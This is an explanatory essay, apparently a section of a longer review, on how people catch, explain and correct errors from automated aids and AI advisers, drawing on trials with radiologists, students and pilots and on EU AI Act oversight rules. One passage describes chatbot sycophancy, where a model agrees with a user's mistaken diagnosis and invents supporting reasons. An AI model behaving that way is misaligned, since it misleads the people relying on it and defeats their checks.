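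*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) reports an online programming experiment in which AI-literate people took less advice from an AI than others did. The difference was largest for bad advice, but they also took less good advice. If a trial tested people only on planted errors, all of this caution would look like skill, so researchers also need to record how much good advice people reject.

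### Warnings

Chatbots often display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students, who judged three cases with two possible diagnoses each. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey that discusses the trial, the warning did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses. The students already gave the advice much less weight than people in such experiments usually do. A warning can't make already sceptical people much more sceptical, so it might still affect more trusting users.

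*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested a stronger instruction on 131 people in four small experiments. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. About 43 of the 216 pieces of advice were wrong, most of them in a stretch in the middle. The researchers told some participants that the AI generally performed well and told others to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

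The cautious group lost about as much from wrong advice as the other group did and gained slightly less from correct advice, so it did no better overall. The period of bad advice didn't help either. Participants reported less trust right afterwards, but once the advice had recovered they performed exactly as well as before. Failures did make the Berlin trainees check more, but those trainees had found out for certain that the aid was wrong. The participants here apparently had only their own impression of the images and could not look anything up.

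Neither experiment can separate detection from correction. With two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one has automatically chosen the right one.

### Knowledge of the subject

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known study of expertise, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the very experienced 45.5 percent.

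Expertise therefore made almost no difference except when the AI was wrong. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only when the AI worked well could conclude that beginners were as safe as veterans. Even the veterans misread more than half of the cases the AI got wrong, although the evidence was on the screen. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because it isn't assigned at random and the radiologists who stay in the job may have been better from the start.

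Newer studies also test AI advice that includes written reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople recruited online judged teaching decisions, and an AI gave incorrect suggestions on some of them. When the AI gave only its verdict, tutors were wrong on 66.0 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, and laypeople on 75.5 percent. The two groups no longer differed significantly when the AI also gave written reasons.

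The tutors kept their advantage when the AI both gave reasons and highlighted the relevant text, which doesn't fit the idea that fluent reasons cancel out expertise. Without any AI, the tutors did not do significantly better than the laypeople on these questions, so confidence in their own judgement may have helped them resist the bare verdict more than knowledge did.

Beginners have the most trouble handling AI errors. In a trial by Teng and colleagues, 111 medical students answered 25 questions in the style of American licensing examinations. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes three groups, which received no AI help, reliable help, or help that was authoritative but flawed. EndoAI (2026), a medical news site, reports that misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.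 With 37 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Teng and colleagues also compared the students' confidence with their accuracy, which matters because a student who is wrong but unsure may still ask someone.

Expertise does not always prevent errors when people use automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Columbia University researchers found that physicians, like laypeople, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Experts who form their own view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two.

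Constant help may prevent people from acquiring expertise. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) paid people to solve a series of logical puzzles. One group received a machine's predictions for the first half, then lost them without warning. In the second half, this group did worse than a group that had never had help, and the drop depended on how blindly people had trusted the predictions. Participants received constant feedback on their answers, so they had the chance to learn from the puzzles. An employer who gives new staff an AI from their first day may therefore end up with overseers who cannot do the work they are supposed to check.

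### Explaining and correcting an error in a text

None of these trials appears to have asked people to explain why the AI went wrong. The puzzle about the clocks shows what an explanation would involve. Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the time is 12:00. His clock must therefore show 12:05, but ChatGPT's solution put it at 11:55, and everything after that was wrong. A pupil who knows nothing about language models can find this mistake by working through the problem, but knowledge of language models alone is not enough to find it.

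Working out what is wrong with an answer thus depends mostly on knowledge of the subject, while AI literacy helps more with understanding why the error occurred. It may lead a user to suspect that a cited book doesn't exist, or that the chatbot gave a general answer because the question left out the patient's age. Such suspicions help the user decide what to look up or add to the question, but they don't supply the correct reference or the right dose.

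Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no false statement to check. If a summary of drug interactions leaves one out, only a reader who already knows about that interaction or consults another source can notice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who chose to take a chatbot's advice gave more detailed responses but did not check them thoroughly and missed key information.

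The user can also be the source of the error. Language models tend to agree with views the user has expressed, a tendency called sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026) therefore scored a chatbot's advice separately from participants' own answers when they ranked items in survival scenarios with its help. If a doctor mentions a mistaken diagnosis in a question, the chatbot may agree and give supporting reasons. Asking the same chatbot again is then a poor way to check the diagnosis, because the second answer is not independent of the first.

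Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong when they know of it and follow the system anyway, as one of the Berlin students did. A course that teaches people to check could reduce the weak form. People may need subject expertise to overcome the strong form, because they have to be sure enough of the evidence to reject a fluent argument against it.

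### Who checks

People seem to differ a great deal in whether they check AI answers at all. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave fact-checking tools to people who were searching for information with a chatbot. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and the decision depended on characteristics of the user. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more inclined to consult several sources.

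A measure of complacency potential should predict such consistent habits, but researchers seem to have given the existing scales to very few users of AI. The closest evidence is about attitudes toward AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels that an AI had suggested. People with more favourable attitudes toward AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions, and so were people for whom a correction took extra effort. Effort depends on the task, so a designer can change it more easily than an employer can change attitudes.

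In Clerc and colleagues' study, by contrast, pupils' answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to AI were unrelated to their final scores (correlation 0.01) and did not reliably predict what they did with the prompts. Clerc and colleagues caution that nobody had validated the questionnaire for that age group. People's opinions of their own competence are not a much better guide. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than novices did.

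### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires competent oversight of high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect and address anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. These abilities cover all three phases of error management. The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, which it names. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

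These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Article 26 doesn't specify what competence is necessary. The Act's preamble specifically mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy" but not knowledge of the subject. An employer could take that as a reason to buy a general AI course, but physicians with 20 hours of such training still did markedly worse when the advice was flawed. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately. The separation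 matters because in Skitka's flight experiments a second crew member working alongside the first made no significant difference.

Employers could test competence directly by planting known errors in an overseer's normal work, as the trials did, and recording which ones the overseer catches, explains and corrects. The articles on oversight do not require such a test, so an organisation could document its overseers' training without finding out whether they can recognise a wrong answer.

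## Why these person variables have been studied less than the automation

Much of the evidence about operators comes from studies of a few dozen people, and some questions have hardly any evidence at all. Several researchers have concluded that their field has neglected the operator in favour of the machine. McBride and colleagues, in their 2014 review, thought more broadly that error management with automation as a whole "is not well understood". They searched research on human-automation interaction and on human error for factors that contribute to error management, and sorted them into automation, person, task and emergent groups.

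The review's 75 references give a rough idea of the balance. About 20 have titles that name a feature of the automation, such as its reliability, its level or the kind of error it makes. About 12 name a characteristic of the operator: four concern complacency potential or another lasting individual difference, three age, two training, two people's mental models of a system and one experience with it. A grant from the US National Institute on Aging helped to pay for the review, which may explain some of the interest in age. Only about six titles concern identifying, managing or recovering from an error or fault, and four of these are about errors and failures in general.

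Titles are a crude guide. For example, the title of the Berlin experiment that trained people with missed alarms mentions the misses but not the training. But an imbalance of nearly two to one is probably too large to come from wording alone.

### Claims of neglect

Researchers often justify studying a topic by saying it has been neglected, so such statements are weak evidence by themselves. Wilkison's *Effects of mental model quality on collaborative system performance* treats a person and an automated system as a team, and describes the variables this introduces, such as a shared understanding of the task, as previously unstudied by automation researchers. By contrast, the thesis *Type of automation failure* says that past research covered both machine-related and human-related factors but overlooked the difference between misses and false alarms, which is a feature of the automation. However,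 its example of a human-related factor is accountability, which an experimenter can create by telling participants that they will have to justify their decisions. Accountability is therefore not a person variable in the same sense as a trait or a body of knowledge.

Even failure detection may have received less attention than one would expect. In a review of the research, MITRE called work on how people detect failures in automated systems "sparse". The early experiments it describes varied the machine. In the 1960s, researchers had people keep a moving target aligned and then, without warning, changed how strongly the controls responded or reversed their direction. A 1965 experiment found that people noticed reversals quickly, apparently because a reversal soon causes large tracking errors. A 1967 experiment found that the time people took varied a great deal. MITRE concluded that how conspicuous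 the failure is matters greatly. Differences between people could also have contributed to the variation in times.

The claim that researchers have neglected explanation and correction has better support, because different groups have made it about different parts of the process. Nikolic and Sarter's *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* reported in 2007 that there was little research on diagnosis and recovery. In 2025, the air traffic study *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* still found limited research on whether changes in operators' condition predict how well they take over.

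### Reviews of trust

Later reviews cover characteristics of people quite thoroughly, but mostly as influences on trust. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed experiments published between January 2002 and June 2013. Its model includes four lasting characteristics of the person (culture, age, gender and personality), four more situational ones (self-confidence, subject expertise, mood and attentional capacity), and what people already know about a system. About a dozen variables describe the system's performance and design, which is not many more than describe the person.

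A later meta-analysis of trust in automation pooled 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. In the group comparisons, human-related factors changed trust by 0.49 standard deviations on average, nearly as much as automation-related factors (0.53). The average correlation with trust was 0.16 for human-related factors and 0.41 for automation-related ones, or about 3 and 17 percent of the variation in trust. Part of that difference may come from measuring people's traits with unreliable questionnaires, whereas a machine's reliability is known exactly. Environmental factors were the only group with too few studies to analyse.

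Kaplan, Kessler and Brill (2021) carried out a similar meta-analysis of 65 articles on trust in AI. They divided variables about the person into characteristics and abilities, and variables about the AI into performance and attributes. Both sets predicted trust, as did the context. They also identified areas with no empirical research.

The many variables in these reviews do not close the gap, because they are causes of trust, and trust is an attitude. In the Berlin experiments, people's trust recovered while they went on checking almost everything. The reviews therefore do not establish whether any of these causes helps an operator find out what has gone wrong.

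Reviews of other outcomes don't show how these person variables affect the handling of automation errors either. One review of empirical studies of human-AI collaboration from 2018 to 2024 found 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, but that outcome doesn't separate noticing an AI's error from repairing it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews research on a feature of the automation, whether it shows what it is doing and why. Its introduction lists the field's central topics, including the design of automation, its level, the effect of its failures and how people take over from it, but training and knowledge are not among them.

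### A recent test of many traits at once

In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) set out to correct what they saw as a lack of attention to individual characteristics. They gave 52 university students questionnaires on 12 characteristics with 28 dimensions in total, including the perfect automation schema. The students then tracked a drifting circle with a joystick while an imperfect aid reported whether four photographs contained a threat (any human figure). Students had to switch away from the tracking display to check the aid.

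This setup suits the question because it records whether people verified the aid's report as well as whether they were right. The researchers calculated how often each student cross-checked, and how often students agreed or disagreed with the aid without checking. They call it "blind reliance" when the aid is silent and a student reports no threat without checking. Someone who does this will make an omission error every time the aid misses a threat.

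Students who scored higher on risk-taking, avoiding decisions and depending on others' advice showed less blind reliance. Rational decision making was also significantly related to blind reliance, but Hidalgo and colleagues call the relationship positive while reporting a negative coefficient. None of the associations they discuss involves the perfect automation schema.

The 28 dimensions and five measures of behaviour give 140 possible correlations, of which about seven would be significant by chance. Hidalgo and colleagues discuss four, all involving blind reliance. Chance alone would produce one or two for that measure, so there may be a real effect among the four, but there is no way to tell which it is. They describe the study as exploratory and ask for larger samples. They also asked students five questions about how well they understood the aid, but did not report whether the answers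 were related to checking. That would have been useful to know, because system knowledge is easier to change than a tendency to avoid decisions.

### The evidence by phase

The table below shows what kind of evidence exists for each person variable in each phase of error management.

| | Detection | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complacency potential** | Correlations and comparisons of high and low scorers | None found | None found |
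| **Training** | Experiments | Experiments on equipment faults, none on why an aid was wrong | Experiments |
| **System knowledge** | A few experiments, mostly on relying on aids and chatbots, and simulator studies of pilots | Experiments on equipment faults, and case reports on automation errors | Experiments and accident reports |

Complacency potential has the fewest findings of any row in the table. The closest evidence on correction is that people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its wrong labels, but those attitudes are not the same trait. Researchers could start to fill this gap with little extra effort by giving the ten-item 2019 scale to everyone who takes part in an experiment on diagnosis. A single experiment would usually be too small to show much, but researchers could pool the results of several.

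The explanation column makes this research look more extensive than it is, because in most of those experiments people diagnosed broken valves and sensors, or a panel with a dead component. A broken sensor in an automatic life-support system counts as an automation error, so this research is relevant. But no experiment appears to have tested whether training or knowledge helps people explain why an automated aid reached a wrong conclusion, for example because it relied on one faulty reading or because that combination of symptoms was new to it.

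For errors of that sort, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Researchers working for the CAA, the British aviation regulator, found incident reports in which crews had misdiagnosed the situation when the automation failed. Some crews disconnected the autopilot after the aircraft went too fast in turbulence, and then strayed from their assigned altitude. The researchers thought pilots who understood the automation better could probably have avoided flying by hand. They also concluded that pilots lack "the right type of knowledge" for controlling the flight path with automation. Both conclusions are plausible, but incident reports leave out crews who knew just as little and had no incident.

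### Reasons for the imbalance

Much of this research is written for people who build machines. Kaplan and colleagues write that their findings will allow designers to build systems that elicit more or less trust, as required. Deere & Company, which makes tractors, helped fund McBride and colleagues' review. A manufacturer can change a tractor's warning display before selling it, but it can't choose which farmer will use it. Still, McBride and colleagues wanted to identify variables that training as well as design could improve, and Hoff and Bashir hoped their model would help with both.

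Researchers have also found that operators in realistic tasks seldom try to explain an error. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) reports that pilots rarely diagnosed errors but completed the flight successfully overall. It probably describes the same 12 pilots as Nikolic and Sarter's later article. An experimenter who wants to compare good and bad explanations may therefore run an expensive simulator for days and collect very few of either.

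The other likely reasons are inferences from how the experiments work, not reasons these researchers give. The most important is probably random assignment. An experimenter can change an aid's reliability by editing a number in a program and randomly assign people to each version, but can't assign them a level of complacency potential. The experimenter has to rely on existing differences between people, recruit enough of them to detect a modest correlation, and consider that high scorers may also differ in other ways.

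Experimenters can assign training and knowledge, so that argument doesn't apply to them. The obstacle is more likely to be the time and number of participants needed. The 88 engineering students in the Berlin experiment on early failures each had about four hours of manual training before the experiment, or roughly 350 hours in all. A researcher can also test the same person with several levels of reliability, but can't undo a person's training. If people's scores in two conditions correlate at 0.6, comparing people with themselves takes only a fifth as many participants as comparing separate groups.

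Many laboratory tasks also end as soon as the participant notices the error. In the 1993 flight task, pressing the key for a gauge both reported the fault and fixed it. In Hidalgo and colleagues' task, participants pulled a trigger to report a threat. The simplicity of these tasks helps them measure detection cleanly, but a participant could score perfectly on either without having to explain an error.

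Explanations are harder to score than key presses. A computer can record a key press to the millisecond, but an explanation needs a marking scheme and at least two people to apply it. Asking for an explanation during the task may also prompt people to think about something they would otherwise have skipped. If the researcher asks afterwards, people may reconstruct reasons they never had, which was already a problem with the Berlin students who misreported the nitrogen flow. A menu of possible faults solves the scoring problem but gives the operator hypotheses that a real control room might not provide.

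Trained professionals are hard to recruit, so most researchers use students. In the 2024 exchange on automation failure, several commentators stressed that industrial operators differ from ordinary drivers in knowledge, expertise and motivation. A student with four hours of training is somewhere between the two. Using students matters less in a study of reliability, because they may respond to a more reliable machine much as professionals do. In a study of knowledge, however, the difference between students and professionals is a large part of what the researcher wants to understand.

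The usual name for complacency may also have had some influence. NLR (2014), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, lists "automation induced complacency" among the harmful behaviours that appear when automation takes over pilots' tasks. Researchers who start from that phrase already assume that automation is the cause, so they will naturally vary the automation first.

### Whether design deserves the greater effort

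Some researchers would defend this imbalance. *Errors and Action Monitoring* endorses the view, associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that people design systems "in which human error is inevitable" and then blame the human. It adds that changing the environment has usually worked much better than using rewards and punishments to reduce errors. Design also has practical advantages over training, which an airline has to give to each new pilot and then refresh. Chapanis's rubber wheel helped every pilot who touched it, including those who had never heard of the problem.

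However, that article compares design with rewards and punishments, which few people would expect to teach an operator where the flow meter is. It doesn't show that design works better than training or knowledge. The article also argues that designers need basic research on people's abilities and limits to avoid building systems that make errors more likely.

A better design may also leave the operator with a harder job. The review of agent transparency describes what researchers call the automation conundrum, in which the operator becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. If a designer removes nine out of ten failures, the operator gets a tenth as much experience of failures and may understand the remaining ones less well. The change can still be well worth making, but it makes training for the remaining failures more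 important.

Strauch (2017) found transport accidents 30 years apart in which operators had made identical errors with automation. Advocates of better design could respond that manufacturers had ignored good advice, and advocates of better training could say the same of airlines. Strauch attributes such errors to an interaction between the automation, the operator's expertise and the training. If this is right, it makes only partial sense to ask which of the three deserves the most effort, because a display that suits an expert may mislead a pilot who has learned only the basic modes.

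The strongest practical argument for more research on operators is that employers select and train them with or without it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2020) set out to identify individual differences that affect the aptitudes airmen need for jobs involving autonomous systems. The US Air Force has to fill those jobs whether or not anyone has validated a test for them. Airlines are in a similar position with training. The ATSB started its research on error management training because the design of such programmes lacked a strong scientific foundation. It recommends spreading this training across ground school, simulator sessions and supervised flights instead of teaching it as a separate course. That may well be the best way to teach it, but it makes the training harder to evaluate, because there is no single course that only some crews have taken. An airline could still introduce the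 new material to a randomly chosen half of its crews a year early and compare how the two halves handle the same planted failure.
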